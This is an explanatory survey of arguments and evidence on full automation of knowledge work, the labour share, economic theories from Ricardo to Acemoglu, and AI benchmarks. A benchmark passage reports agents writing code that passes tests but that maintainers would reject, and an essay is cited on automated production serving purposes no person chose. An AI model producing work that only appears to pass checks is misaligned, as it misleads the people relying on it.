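# Automation of all knowledge work and the economic end state of capital: arguments and evidence

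## The claim and the terms it uses

Full automation means that machines can do every kind of paid work without human help, at a cost competitive with wages. Economists have studied parts of this idea for decades, and central bankers now give speeches about it because of progress in artificial intelligence. Much of the debate concerns the prediction that owners of capital will keep replacing workers, starting in offices, until machines do all the work and nearly all income goes to the machines' owners.

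Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, write of the "inevitable automation of all human labor", and they founded a company, Mechanize, to help bring it about. Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, use "capital dominance" for a state in which all national income goes to the owners of capital, and they derive a condition that determines whether it arises.

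The prediction is easier to examine as a chain of premises:

1. Firms gain by replacing labour with capital wherever capital is cheaper.
2. Machines will become able to do all knowledge work, and later all physical work.
3. Machines will do this work more cheaply than people.
4. No new kind of work, and no work that stays human, restores labour's place.
5. So nearly all income goes to the owners of capital.
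6. So people without capital depend on redistribution.

Ability and cost are separate premises because a machine may be able to do a job and still cost more than the person who does it now. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of growth models, Trammell and Korinek (2023) argue that the cost premise is easier to accept. Suppose a robot that can do a worker's job has a fixed price in goods. If wages keep rising with general technical progress, the robot eventually becomes cheaper than the worker, even if robots never improve. This argument assumes that such a robot can be built at some price, so it doesn't support the ability premise. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) reaches a similar result with a different model, in which machines become more productive at every task as data accumulate, until capital undercuts labour in almost all of them.

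The most interesting objections are to the premise that no human work will restore labour's share of income. The usual argument for this premise is that if machines can do everything people can and also outnumber them, the machines' owners will collect more income than workers do, just as the world's non-Italians together earn more than its Italians. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* makes this comparison but calls the argument too quick, since buyers may want some goods because a person made or performed them.

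The strength of the last premise depends on how many people own nothing. According to Trammell's essay with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Capital in the 22nd Century*, about a quarter of Americans have no wealth, or have debts larger than their assets. Without wages, they would have to live on transfers of some kind. The best-known proposal is a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone.

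### Capital and the two shares

Capital here means anything productive, other than human labour, that someone can own, such as machines, buildings, software, chips and robots. In a barber's shop, it includes the chair and the scissors. Money can buy capital but is not capital in this sense.

National income divides roughly into the labour share, the fraction people earn by working, and the capital share, the fraction they earn by owning assets. In rich countries the capital share has historically ranged from 20 to 40 percent. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Estimating the U.S. labor share*, calculates the labour share by dividing workers' compensation over a period by output over the same period.

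That ratio is now at a record low. *Fed's Barr* (Reuters 2026) put it at 52.8 percent for the second quarter of 2026, after decades between 60 and 65 percent. Most of the fall came before AI, so the record low does not show that the prediction is coming true. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips 2026) plots a series for businesses outside farming that has stayed mostly between 54 and 57 percent since 2010. The economist Gregory Daco, cited in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg 2026), argues that even the recent productivity gains predate AI.

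The Tax Foundation, in *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, points out that the income left over after wages includes depreciation and taxes, including tariffs, which no owner of capital receives. Once it removes those items, labour's share of the remaining income is within its historical range. Michael Barr, a governor of the US central bank, accepts part of this. In a November speech summarised by EconoTimes (2026) in *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, he said that changes in how statisticians assign income explain some of the decline, but that a downward trend remains after adjusting for them. The fall is probably real but smaller than the headline number suggests.

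### Tasks, jobs and the border of knowledge work

A task is one type of work, such as reviewing a contract, and a job is a bundle of tasks. Automation means that a machine does a task in place of a person. Augmentation means that a machine helps a person do it better or faster.

The same software can automate a task and augment the worker whose job includes it. Barr (2026), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, gives the example of spreadsheets, which took over the lower-skilled parts of basic accounting and made accountants more productive. The number of automated tasks therefore does not directly give the number of lost jobs. The prediction of full automation concerns the point at which a job has no tasks left for a person to do.

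Knowledge work is work whose product is information, judgement or communication. In job statistics it corresponds roughly to management, professional, sales and office occupations.

Software engineering is clearly knowledge work. Engineers start from text and conversation and produce text that a computer runs, and almost nothing in the job requires a body.

Some jobs, such as nursing, combine knowledge work with physical work. Statisticians count registered nurses as professionals, and nurses spend a good part of a shift charting, handing over to colleagues, judging whether a patient is getting worse and explaining discharge sheets to families. They also turn patients in bed, find veins and change dressings. If software took over every knowledge task on the ward, the hospital would still need people for the physical work, though perhaps fewer of them, or people with different training and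 pay. So "all knowledge work" has to mean all knowledge tasks. Automating them would eliminate some occupations but only shrink others.

Judges raise a different difficulty. A judgment consists entirely of information and reasoning, and a machine might draft one that lawyers could not tell from a real one. The draft would still bind nobody, because the law gives the power to decide a case to a person who holds an office. A machine can therefore be able to do all of a judge's intellectual work without being able to replace the judge. Legislators will decide whether it ever does, however capable AI becomes. In the premises above, ability to do knowledge work means ability to produce the output. The premise about labour's place covers work that stays human because of law, custom or the customer's preference.

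### The elasticity of substitution

If machines become much more plentiful, whether their owners' share of income rises or falls depends on how easily machines can substitute for people, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. In an example from Albrecht (2026), *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, wages rise 10 percent relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20 percent more equipment per worker, so the elasticity is about 2. Economists call capital and labour gross complements when the elasticity is below 1 and gross substitutes when it is above 1.

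The standard way to turn this into income shares is a production function with a constant elasticity. In Trammell and Korinek's notation, leaving out the terms for technology, output Y depends on capital K and labour L like this:

Y = [a·K^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (ε − 1)/ε

Here ε is the elasticity and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the starting shares. Assume that competition pays each input what its last unit adds to output. Multiplying that payment by the quantity of each input gives total capital income and total labour income, and dividing one by the other leaves a short formula:

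capital share ÷ labour share = a/(1 − a) × (K/L)^ρ

If capital receives one third of income, capital income is half of labour income, a ratio of 0.5. The effect of a tenfold increase in capital per worker depends on the elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1, so the ratio falls by a factor of ten to 0.05 and the capital share falls to about 5 percent. With an elasticity of 1, ρ is 0 and the shares don't change. With an elasticity of 2, ρ is 0.5, so the ratio grows by the square root of ten to 1.58 and the capital share rises to about 61 percent. The same function also gives output and the wage.

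| Elasticity | Capital share after the change | Output | Wage per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 1.4 times as high | 2.0 times as high |
| 1 | 33% | 2.2 times as high | 2.2 times as high |
| 2 | 61% | 3.0 times as high | 1.7 times as high |

The 5 percent result surprises people who expect more machines to bring their owners more income. Trammell and Patel explain it with an analogy to hammers. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as hammers accumulate, they lose value and hands become more valuable. Labour in that world is a bottleneck, meaning output cannot keep growing without it, however much there is of everything else.

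Most of the evidence suggests that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour has so far been below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found very robust evidence, at least for the United States, that capital does not substitute easily for labour. The French economist Thomas Piketty argued that the accumulation of capital widens inequality by itself. Trammell and Patel conclude that he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future, once AI pushes the elasticity above 1. The premise that nearly all income goes to capital therefore requires a change in the technology of production, since on these estimates adding more of today's machines would tend to lower the capital share.

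Even an elasticity above 1 does not take the capital share to 100 percent. In the example with an elasticity of 2, a hundredfold rise in capital per worker gives a capital share of 83 percent, and a thousandfold rise gives 94 percent. The share approaches 100 percent only if capital grows without limit, and Albrecht doubts that it will. People keep saving only while the return on capital covers wear, obsolescence and some reward for waiting, which Albrecht puts at 3 to 5 percent a year. With an elasticity of 2, the return on each unit of capital falls towards a floor of a third of its starting level. If that floor is too low to cover the costs, accumulation stops and the capital share settles short of 100 percent, perhaps at 60 or 70 percent. Rapid progress in AI makes this more likely in one respect, because chips and models become obsolete sooner. Albrecht accepts that the capital share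 may rise a great deal, but regards a labour share of zero as a special case that needs its own defence.

### Four end states that people run together

People who discuss an economy in which capital takes everything usually mix together four outcomes: labour's share of income falls to zero, wages fall, ownership concentrates, and the economy stops serving people at all. Any of them could happen without some of the others.

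The labour share is the fraction of output paid to workers. Total wages equal output multiplied by this share, so if output grows twentyfold while the labour share falls from 60 percent to 6 percent, workers as a group earn twice as much as before. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* (Trammell 2025) bases its theoretical argument on this identity. Almost every economic model implies that full automation would greatly raise output and greatly lower the labour share, but theory alone cannot determine which effect is larger. If machines are close but imperfect substitutes for people, each worker gains a little from every additional machine, and wages can rise without limit while the labour share falls toward zero.

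Machines that are perfect substitutes for workers do not have to drive wages to zero either. In the simplest version, which Trammell and Korinek write as Y = AK + BL, each worker adds B to output however many machines there are. The wage therefore stays at B, and the labour share goes to zero only because the number of machines grows. Smaller changes can also lower the labour share without lowering wages. In the baseline calibration of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), a 10 percent increase in the stock of AI capital raises the wage by about 0.35 percent and output by about 1.38 percent, so the labour share falls by about 1 percent. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that further automation in the United States would lower the labour share and raise average wages, though pay in some sectors could fall.

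Wages can also fall. In Trammell's models, this happens when investors move capital from tools that make workers productive into robots that work without them, or when many machines leave each worker with fewer natural resources to work with. Barnett and colleagues expect wages to collapse, possibly to below what a person needs to survive, but think most people will be far better off because returns on savings and government transfers will replace pay. People with other sources of income can therefore see their wages fall without their total income falling.

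The effect of a zero labour share on inequality depends on who owns capital. If every citizen held an equal stake in all capital, a labour share of zero would give everyone the same income. Actual holdings are very unequal. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 when one person has everything, is 0.42 for US income before redistribution and 0.75 for US wealth. Trammell and Patel calculate that if everyone's wealth consisted of the same mix of assets, the loss of labour income would by itself raise the income Gini to around 0.75. Inequality would keep growing after that only if some owners persistently saved more than others or earned higher returns, which could happen under any labour share.

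All of these outcomes depend on the income reaching human beings. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, identifies two conditions that Trammell and Patel leave largely unstated: property claims hold indefinitely at unlimited scale, and a functioning human government can tax the owners. Without these conditions, a person who holds shares in every robot factory on Earth might receive nothing from them, and the factories might go on producing for purposes that no person chose. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, worry about a less extreme version of this problem. They believe that an end to labour scarcity would challenge democratic stability as well as the distribution of income, and a government that no longer answered to its citizens would have little reason to share the proceeds with them.

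## Whether the profit motive pushes firms to replace labour

Economists have argued for two centuries about what happens to workers when employers find machines cheaper than labour. In a chapter added to the 1821 edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, David Ricardo withdrew, as far as workers were concerned, his earlier opinion that labour-saving machines helped everyone. He had thought that if stocking makers needed fewer workers, the capital that used to pay the displaced workers would hire them to make something else, and everybody would enjoy cheaper stockings.

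He gave a worked example. A capitalist has £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 pays wages. In a normal year the workers produce food and other necessaries worth £15,000, which replaces the £13,000 and leaves a profit of £2,000. One year he has half of them build a machine instead, and he ends the year with a machine and necessaries worth £7,500 each. He spends his usual £2,000 on himself and still owns £20,000 of capital. But only £5,500 of it can now pay wages, so he can employ about 42 percent as many people as before.

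Employment in this example depends on gross output, while the capitalist cares about net income, the part left after wages and other costs. A machine that raises net income is worth buying even if gross output falls. Ricardo concluded that the workers' opinion that machinery often hurts them "is not founded on prejudice and error".

David Ricardo expected much of the harm machinery did to workers to be temporary. Cheaper goods would let capitalists save more out of the same profit, and the new savings would hire people again. He also admitted that he had simplified by assuming a sudden invention, since machines usually arrive gradually and absorb new savings instead of existing wages. "Machinery and labour are in constant competition", he wrote, and a machine often can't be used until wages rise. He thought America had less reason than England to use machinery, because cheap food kept labour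 cheap. In 1962 the historian H. J. Habakkuk argued the opposite, that American firms mechanised early because free land made workers scarce and expensive. Both assume that whether firms mechanise depends on the price of labour relative to the machine.

### Marx on competition and the profit rate

Ricardo's capitalist could leave the machine alone and be no worse off. In *Capital Volume One*, Marx explained why most firms do not have that option. Suppose every workshop in a trade makes 12 articles a day and sells them for 1 shilling (12 pence) each. Materials cost 6 pence an article, the day's wage is 5 shillings, and the owner keeps 1 shilling a day. Then one owner finds a way to make 24 articles a day, and he cuts the price to 10 pence to sell them all. He now takes in 20 shillings a day, pays 12 for materials and 5 for wages, and keeps 3.

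His rivals still spend elevenpence on each article, so they lose money at tenpence and have to adopt the new method or close. Once they have all adopted it, the price falls to ninepence and the owner who started the change is back to a profit of one shilling a day. This can happen even if nobody in the trade wants fewer workers.

The same reasoning limits mechanisation, as Marx showed in a passage of *Capital Vol. III Part III* that Friedrich Engels worked up from Marx's notes after his death. In the example, an article costs 20 shillings to make: 17½ for materials, ½ for wear on equipment and 2 for wages. A new machine that halves the labour but triples the wear saves one shilling in wages and adds one in wear, so the cost is still 20 shillings and the owner has no reason to buy it. Firms that follow profit therefore replace labour only where that lowers cost. A machine that saves a great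 deal of work can go unused for decades where labour is cheap.

Marx nevertheless expected machinery to keep growing relative to wages, and thought this would undermine profit. In his theory, a machine passes on to its product only the value of the labour that went into making it, while workers create more value than their wages cost. That surplus is the source of all profit. In an example from *Capital Vol. III*, wages of £100 always yield a surplus of £100. The profit rate is 66⅔ percent when the firm also spends £50 on machinery and materials, but 20 percent when it spends £400 on them. Total profit can still grow as the rate falls. If wages rise from 2 million to 3 million and spending on machinery and materials rises from 4 million to 15 million, total profit rises by half while the profit rate falls by half.

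Marx, in *The Fragment on Machines*, a passage from his notebooks of 1857–58 (the *Grundrisse*), followed the tendency to its end. He pictured an automatic system of machinery in which the human being stands beside production as "watchman and regulator". Output then depends on science and hardly at all on hours worked. Firms would have cut labour time to a minimum in an economy that still measured wealth by labour time, which is why he called capital a "moving contradiction". At that point, he wrote, "production based on exchange value breaks down". He welcomed this, since he expected workers to take over the surplus and turn the time saved into free time for all. (The philosopher Nick Land later treated capital as an agent with ends of its own.)

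Marx also made a social argument that does not depend on his theory of value. He wrote in *Capital Vol. III Part III* that if technology reduced the absolute number of workers needed, it "would cause a revolution", because most people would have no place in the economy.

### Okishio's theorem and a model of full automation

Marx argued that each firm gains for a while from a new method, then loses the gain when rivals copy it, leaving the whole economy with a lower profit rate. In 1961 the Japanese economist Nobuo Okishio proved that this cannot happen if real wages stay the same and firms adopt only methods that cut their costs at current prices. Once prices have adjusted, the general profit rate rises, provided that the change affects an industry that supplies workers' consumption directly or indirectly. Nakatani and Hagiwara (1997) give a short proof with two industries in *Product Innovation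 and the Rate of Profit*.

A one-good economy is enough to show the arithmetic. Producing each unit uses up some of the good as machinery and some as wages, and the profit rate is what is left divided by those costs. The numbers here are illustrative.

| Method | Machinery per unit | Wages per unit | Profit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 0.50 | 0.30 | 25% |
| New method, same real wage | 0.60 | 0.15 | 33% |
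| New method, same split between wages and profit | 0.60 | 0.24 | 19% |
| No labour at all | 0.70 | 0 | 43% |

The new method uses more machinery and half the labour. At the old wage it raises the profit rate, as Okishio's theorem predicts. Marx got a falling rate because he held the split between wages and profit constant, which in this example means the hourly wage rises by 60 percent. Both results are correct under their own assumptions. Nakatani and Hagiwara conclude that if the profit rate falls over the long run, rising real wages must be the cause, and that replacing workers with machines is not enough to lower it.

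Some Marxists reject the theorem. Freeman, in *A general refutation of Okishio's theorem*, claims it fails once the analysis follows prices through time instead of comparing two equilibria. Others object that firms choose methods during price wars, or misjudge how long equipment will last. Nakatani and Hagiwara reply that these objections hold only if firms' expectations stay wrong permanently. They accept one counterexample, in which a single process yields several products.

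The table's last row matters most for full automation. With no wages to pay, the profit rate depends only on how much machinery it takes to make a unit of output, and it stays positive as long as machines can produce more than they use up. *AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (Song, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion with a model of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could replace labour across most kinds of work. Firms in the model start to adopt AGI in earnest when it becomes cheaper than the wage. In Song's illustration, AGI's cost matches the wage in period 31, when AGI has taken over 16 percent of tasks. AGI could do 99 percent of tasks by period 40, but firms do not reach that level until period 49. By then the amount of human labour has fallen from 100 to 1.6, and the profit rate has fallen from 86 percent to under 5 percent.

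This fall in profit follows from Song's explicit premise that only living labour creates new value, while AGI merely transfers existing value. On that premise, profit must disappear once firms employ no workers. If the premise is dropped, the owner of an automated factory still receives goods worth more than the goods the factory consumes, and can spend or reinvest the difference. The labour theory of value is therefore a poor reason to expect falling profits to stop firms short of full automation. Marx's worry about a population with no place in the economy does not depend on the theory.

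In Song's model, human labour shrinks only if AGI takes over tasks faster than new fields of work appear. The rate at which new work appears matters in any theory, but Song simply assumes that the total amount of work grows by 1 percent per period. Other economists have tried to explain where new work comes from.

### Cheap labour and the invention of new tasks

John Hicks proposed in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that a rise in the price of one input spurs inventions that use less of it. He thought most inventions saved labour because wages had long been rising relative to the cost of capital. W. E. G. Salter objected in 1960 that firms want to cut total costs, whether by saving labour or anything else. A rise in wages makes firms use less labour with the methods they already know, but it doesn't explain why inventors would look for labour-saving methods in particular.

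Daron Acemoglu's theory of directed technical change, which he developed from the late 1990s, answers Salter by looking at what inventors earn. Inventors earn more from inventions that help produce something expensive, which favours scarce inputs, and from inventions that many people can use, which favours plentiful ones. Which effect is stronger depends on how easily the inputs substitute for each other. If capital and labour are complements, the theory can account for stable income shares. When labour takes an unusually large share, inventors profit most from making labour more productive. Labour then becomes less of a bottleneck and its share falls back. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo later found that countries with faster-ageing workforces, where middle-aged production workers are becoming scarce, adopt more industrial robots.

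Trammell and Patel use the same theory to argue that inventors concentrate on making human workers more productive only as long as people are hard to replace. Innovation has mostly saved labour, which they take as evidence that labour is the scarce input. But if an economy had a hundred workers and a thousand robots that could do the same work, making the robots 1 percent better would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1 percent better.

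In *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018), Acemoglu and Restrepo apply the idea to tasks. Imagine that production consists of 100 tasks and buyers spend the same amount on each. Machines do 40 and people do 60, so labour's share is 60 percent. Inventors can automate a task that people do now, or invent a new task to replace the oldest one. The model assumes that people have the greatest advantage over machines in the newest tasks. If inventors automate five tasks, labour's share falls to 55 percent. If they also replace five old automated tasks with new ones that people do, it returns to 60. Market forces push inventors towards this second kind of work in the following way:

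1. Firms automate some tasks, and the displaced workers compete for the tasks that remain. Wages fall relative to the cost of machines.
2. Because labour is now cheaper, automating the next task saves less money, so inventions that automate tasks earn less.
3. Cheap labour makes new tasks for people more profitable, so inventions that create them earn more.
4. Researchers move from automation to new tasks.
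5. People do more tasks again, wages recover, and automation becomes attractive once more. The two kinds of invention settle at a pace that keeps labour's share steady.

Even within the model, the loop fails if capital is cheap enough relative to wages in the long run, because firms then automate every task. Wages can fall only to the cost of staying alive, so a machine that costs less than that is cheaper than a worker at any wage people can accept. A lasting improvement in the tools for inventing automation would do less damage, because the economy would settle again, though with a smaller share of income for labour. AI that is good at writing automation software but poor at thinking up jobs for people would be such an improvement.

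The most doubtful assumption is that people will have the advantage in new tasks. Tractors replaced horses, even though horses were cheap, because nobody could think of new work that horses did better. The economist Wassily Leontief warned in the 1980s that workers could be replaced in the same way. Ray and Mookherjee (2021), in *Growth, automation, and the long-run share of labor*, object that Acemoglu and Restrepo build this advantage into their model by assumption. In Ray and Mookherjee's own model, inventors can improve machines, robots or people with equal ease. Capital keeps growing while the number of people does not, so research never ends up favouring people, and labour's share of income tends to zero even though wages may rise without limit.

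That conclusion has conditions too. It requires that robots can eventually make robots without human help, that every sector can be automated, and that people cannot keep getting better at one occupation forever. It also requires that people do not shift their spending towards things humans make as they grow richer. If any of these conditions fails, labour can keep a positive share of income. Ray and Mookherjee also assume that automating every task is already technically possible, which was a large assumption in 2021.

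### The historical record

For most of the industrial era, the shares of income going to capital and labour hardly moved. John Maynard Keynes called this "a bit of a miracle" in 1939, and Nicholas Kaldor later listed it among the basic facts that a theory of growth should explain. Trammell and Patel think the shares were stable because production needed both capital and labour, so spending on the two grew in step, as it does for left and right shoes. About 40 percent of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2 percent do now. Firms replaced labour on a huge scale over that period, but labour as a whole kept its share of income for most of it.

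New work is a large part of the explanation. In *New Frontiers* (2024), David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller compared successive editions of the US Census Bureau's index of job titles. They estimate that around 60 percent of American workers in 2018 had kinds of jobs that did not exist in 1940, such as wind turbine technician and conference planner. Some new titles may only be narrower names for old work, so the figure probably overstates how many of the tasks are new. The study also found that new work appears faster in occupations where inventions complement what workers produce, and more slowly where inventions automate their work.

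The same study's findings for recent decades are less reassuring. Between 1940 and 1980, much of the new work was in middle-paid factory and clerical jobs. Since 1980 it has been mainly in highly paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services. Automation has cut demand for labour more strongly over the past four decades than it did before, while the effect of inventions that complement workers has not grown. New work still seems to appear as automation removes old work, but it is not keeping pace.

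Labour's share of income in the United States has fallen over part of that period, but the size of the fall depends a great deal on the data series. *Resolving the automation paradox*, by Autor and B. N. Kausik, cites official data in which the share fell from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019, a drop of more than 9 points in 32 years. The share has since reached a record low of 52.8 percent. For its own estimates the paper uses a different series, in which the share fell by about 0.1 percent a year between 1954 and 2019, or roughly 4 to 6 points in 65 years.

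Economists have offered five main explanations for the decline:

- New technology made it cheaper to use machines in place of people.
- Firms moved labour-intensive production abroad.
- Sales shifted to a few very profitable firms that pay out little of their revenue in wages.
- Unions lost bargaining power.
- The population aged and fewer new firms started up.

Only the technological explanation relies on the mechanism that Ricardo and Marx described. The others would lower labour's share even if machines replaced no workers.

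Evidence from other countries is mixed. *Resolving the automation paradox* finds that labour's share rose slightly on average between 1995 and 2021 in eleven other rich economies, including Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom. Firms there had access to much the same machines as American firms, which suggests that institutions or market structure explain part of the American fall. But Ray and Mookherjee cite Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman (2014), who found that labour's share fell worldwide and attributed a substantial part of the fall to cheaper capital goods, after allowing for profit margins and workers' skills.

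Pay has still risen, and *Resolving the automation paradox* attributes about 16 percent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the decline in labour's share of income. The estimate assumes competitive markets. If labour's share fell because dominant firms kept more of the proceeds, the decline would have lowered wages.

### Whether anyone can choose otherwise

The founders of Mechanize think the profit motive is enough to ensure that firms will replace labour. American workers earn about $18 trillion a year, and workers worldwide about $60 trillion, and the company has described those sums as the market for replacing them. In *The Future of AI Is Already Written* (2025), the founders argue that nobody chooses the course of technology, because inventions appear soon after they become possible, often from several people at once, and societies with no contact developed similar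 tools. They expect AI that does a whole job to be more competitive than AI that only assists, so they think somebody will build it and everyone else will have to follow.

Ricardo had already applied this reasoning to governments. He argued that if a state discouraged machinery, capital would move abroad and workers would lose more than they would from the machines. Machines at home still needed people to build and run them. Full automation would remove that benefit to workers, but the threat of capital flight would remain.

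Simultaneous invention is good evidence that somebody will invent a profitable machine, but weaker evidence about how widely people will use it. France gets about two thirds of its electricity from nuclear power, while Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, although engineers in both countries know the same physics.

Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, in *Power and Progress* (2023), argue that societies also influence which machines get invented. They read the past thousand years as showing that workers gained from new technology when it created tasks for them and when they had enough power to claim part of the proceeds. They cite renewable energy as a model for steering innovation. Governments subsidised wind and solar power and put a price on carbon, which drew researchers to the field, and costs fell until the new technology could compete without much help. They want governments to do the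 same for AI that makes workers more useful. Acemoglu's research with Restrepo and Andrea Manera suggests that the US tax code currently favours automation instead, since it taxes labour at 25 percent or more and equipment and software at roughly 5 percent.

How far policy can steer automation depends on how much cheaper the machine is than the worker. Taxing labour and software equally would change their relative price by around a fifth. That could change a firm's choice when the machine costs nearly as much as the worker, which is the kind of marginal automation that Acemoglu and Restrepo consider most wasteful. It would not change the choice when the machine does the job for a tenth of the wage. Only a legal ban, such as the rule that a judge must be a person, keeps people in a job however cheap the machine is, and it applies only in the country that passes it. Song's recommendation that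 governments phase in AGI in critical sectors has the same weakness if other countries move faster.

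## Whether AI can do all knowledge work

How capable AI appears depends a great deal on the test. The leading models answer almost every question correctly on exam-style tests. OpenAI's launch announcement for one of them, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems.

The same model scored far lower on office documents. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, published results for GDP.pdf, a benchmark of questions about long professional documents full of tables, footnotes and exclusions. Experts broke the correct answers down into 1,275 criteria for 100 documents. GPT-6 Astra came first but met every criterion on only 33.2 percent of tasks. Each task has about 13 criteria, so a model that met each one 92 percent of the time, independently, would meet all of them about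 a third of the time. Most of what the model wrote may well have been right, but a client who needs the whole answer to be right would still have to check it.

### How researchers test AI on real work

OpenAI's benchmark GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience drew the tasks from their own work, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other experts in the occupation compare the AI's version with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and pick the better one or call a tie. When GDPval launched in 2025, the best model won or tied 47.6 percent of the comparisons. In OpenAI's updated results, the best model wins or ties about 74 percent. The updated results are older than GPT-6 Astra, so current models probably do better.

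Each GDPval task comes with the information needed to do it, so nobody has to find out what the client wants. The score doesn't show how bad the losing entries are, and one disastrous contract can cost more than many good ones save. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval and two similar benchmarks for the research institute Epoch AI. They expect the scores to rise as AI becomes more useful, but think the tasks are too self-contained for even a high score to mean that AI can automate a profession.

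The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 whole projects that freelancers did for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation, data analysis and web development. An agent is a model that uses software tools and works through many steps on its own. Scale AI, the data company that built the index with the Center for AI Safety, puts the median project at about 11.5 hours of work and $200. The agent has to deliver the finished project, and human evaluators compare it with the professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the automation rate as the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good.

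That rate was 2.5 percent in October 2025, or six of 240 projects. By July 2026 it had reached 16.1 percent, or about 39 projects (Import AI, 2026). Many of the projects require video, audio or 3D models, which office workers rarely produce, so the index may understate what AI can do in an ordinary office.

The nonprofit METR measures how long a task can get before agents start to fail, and it explains the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For most tasks, METR pays skilled engineers to do the work and records how long they take. It then gives an agent six attempts at each one and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the probability p that the agent completes a task that takes a person t hours is:

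p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so the horizon is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. With a horizon of 2 hours and a β of 1, the agent would complete 67 percent of one-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks. The hours measure how hard a task is for a person, and the agent usually finishes several times faster.

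In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR estimated a horizon of about 110 minutes for o3, then one of OpenAI's best models. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It had too few long tasks, and as of January it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks it rated at eight hours or more (METR 2026). The estimates also depend on the statistical methods used. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20 percent.

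*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published in November, uses much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but the models remain weaker at judgement than at coding.

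METR gives three reasons why even an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. The human times come from people new to the project, who work more slowly than its regular staff. Nearly all the tasks are in software, machine learning or cybersecurity. A program can score the tasks, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score.

Code can also pass every test and still be bad. METR (2026) found that maintainers, who decide what goes into a project's code, would have rejected roughly half of the test-passing changes that agents from 2024 and 2025 wrote for a popular coding benchmark. METR doesn't treat this as a fundamental limit, because the agents had no chance to respond to feedback as a human programmer would.

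*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that grades code changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. Their company, Cognition, sells a coding agent. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the agent works alone on a real issue in an open-source project, and graders apply hidden tests and a maintainer-written checklist covering correct behaviour, damage to other parts of the program, style and the project's conventions. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) announced a new version that also grades changes on whether a maintainer would merge them. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent, the best score in the company's own comparison. FrontierCode doesn't test whether an agent can choose which issues deserve fixing, which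 is also part of a programmer's job.

### What exposure estimates measure

To get a figure for every occupation, economists usually estimate exposure, meaning how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. The best-known estimates come from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), for which Tyna Eloundou and colleagues had people and a language model judge American work tasks from written descriptions. A task counted as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering its quality. About 15 percent of tasks met that standard with the model alone, and between 47 and 56 percent did with software built on top of it.

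People often misread such figures as the share of jobs that AI will destroy. The raters judged descriptions of the work and did not watch anyone use AI to do it. A task counts as exposed whether the software replaces the worker or makes the worker twice as fast. The estimate also leaves out what the software costs and whether any firm has bought it. Finding out whether exposed occupations have lost jobs requires employment data.

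Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested AI on more than 6,000 tasks from the US government's catalogue of occupations, using over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers. AI improved gradually across a broad range of tasks, and the study found little evidence of sudden jumps in narrow areas. The sample includes only text tasks that a language model could plausibly attempt, so the study can't measure how much work AI is unable to do.

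### One job, task by task

AI research is one of the best-measured occupations, because the companies that employ the researchers also log what their agents do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses an Epoch AI classification that splits the job into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new training method makes a model better at long tasks. People still decide whether the question is worth the computing time. OpenAI found in September that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote. The researcher then has to design a test of long-task ability. Newsroom America reported that when METR had models design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

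Agents are much more useful once the work involves code, but their results are uneven. OpenAI's November follow-up, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated that agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for faults, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. When experiments break, researchers now often ask an agent instead of a colleague, and one OpenAI team has stopped holding office hours because attendance fell. Researchers also use agents more than they did in January to analyse and communicate results, though people still judge which results to pursue.

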